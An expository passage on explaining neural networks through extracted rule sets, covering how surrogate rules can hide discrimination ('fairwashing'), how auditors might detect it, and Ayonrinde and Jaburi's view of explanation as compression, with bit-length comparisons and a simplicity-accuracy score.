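A rule set can also hide the discrimination without losing any fidelity on current applicants. Suppose all members of the group live in one postal district and nobody else does. A rule that requires more than $40,000 from residents of that district, and more than $30,000 from everyone else, matches the network for every current applicant without mentioning the group. Switching an applicant's group membership while keeping the address the same would still reveal the discrimination. For this kind of reason, Sullivan suggests that a surrogate may have to pass both the map test and the elimination test.

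Because a network can have several equally faithful surrogates, the bank with the postal rule could publish whichever one looks most innocent, a practice known as fairwashing. Sullivan suggests that auditors could use several methods together, because a trick that works against one may not work against the others, but warns that several explanations at once can confuse ordinary users.

A rule set that is exact for all possible inputs must include group membership, because the network's output depends on it. A program could search the rules for two applicants who differ only in membership but get different decisions. A rule set too long to read may therefore be more useful for detecting discrimination than a short, understandable one.

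### Explanation as compression

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *Evaluating Explanations* that good explanations compress observations by using regularities in them. For example, one equation and a starting position give a pendulum's position at thousands of different moments. In their other paper, they add that compression isn't enough, since a zip file doesn't necessarily help anyone understand the original file.

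We can compare the lengths of four exact descriptions of the 21-input unit, counting 21 bits to mark which inputs appear in a rule, 5 bits for the number 11, and 32 bits for each weight or threshold.

| Description of the unit | Length in bits |
|---|---|
| One M-of-N rule | 26 |
| The weights and the threshold | 704 |
| A table with the output for every combination of inputs | 2.1 million |
| 352,716 plain rules | 7.4 million |

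The plain rules have perfect fidelity, but they are more than three times as long as a complete table of the unit's outputs and over 10,000 times as long as the unit's weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi question the point of a highly complex description when the network itself can serve as a causal model. Plain rules may still be easier to search than weights, but on this view that doesn't make them a good explanation.

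But the result depends on how one measures simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss three measures: the number of things an explanation mentions, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. By the first two measures, the plain rules are far more complex than the M-of-N rule. By the third, they are almost as simple, because a very short program can print a rule for every set of 11 inputs. Such a program is little help to a reader who hasn't noticed the pattern. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that choosing the right measure is still an open question.

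They also accept that simplicity can conflict with accuracy, and suggest looking for explanations that can't be made simpler without becoming less accurate. One method they favor, called compact proofs, uses an explanation to prove that a network achieves at least a certain accuracy. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but is the longest proof. A good explanation allows a much shorter proof of a minimum accuracy close to the exact figure.

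A frontier doesn't determine which point on it is best, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give a formula that combines both aims in one score:

$$\text{score}(E) = \log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

The first term is higher if explanation *E* makes the observed data more probable, and *k*(*E*) is the explanation's complexity. They call an explanation "hard to vary", one respect in which it can be good, if no small change to it would improve the score.

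For the income network, this formula strongly favors the short rule list over the exact one as a description of how the network treats ordinary people. The short list has 553 rules and matches the network on 99.2% of test cases. Over 10,000 such cases, its mistakes lower the first term by about 670 bits. The exact list avoids this loss but needs 12,249 more rules. Even at 10 bits per rule, it would take about 1.8 million cases for the extra rules to save more bits than they add.

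The rule set that compresses best includes an exception if stating it takes fewer bits than correcting the errors made without it. In the bank example, the income rule is wrong about 2% of applicants, and correcting those errors takes about 1,400 bits for 10,000 people. An exception for the protected group would take perhaps 50 bits, so a rule set that compresses well would include it. But if the network mistreated only one applicant in 10,000, correcting the rule's one error would take only about 15 bits, and the rule would compress better without the exception. Someone looking for rare but serious faults should therefore prefer the long exact rule set, even though it is the worse explanation by this standard.
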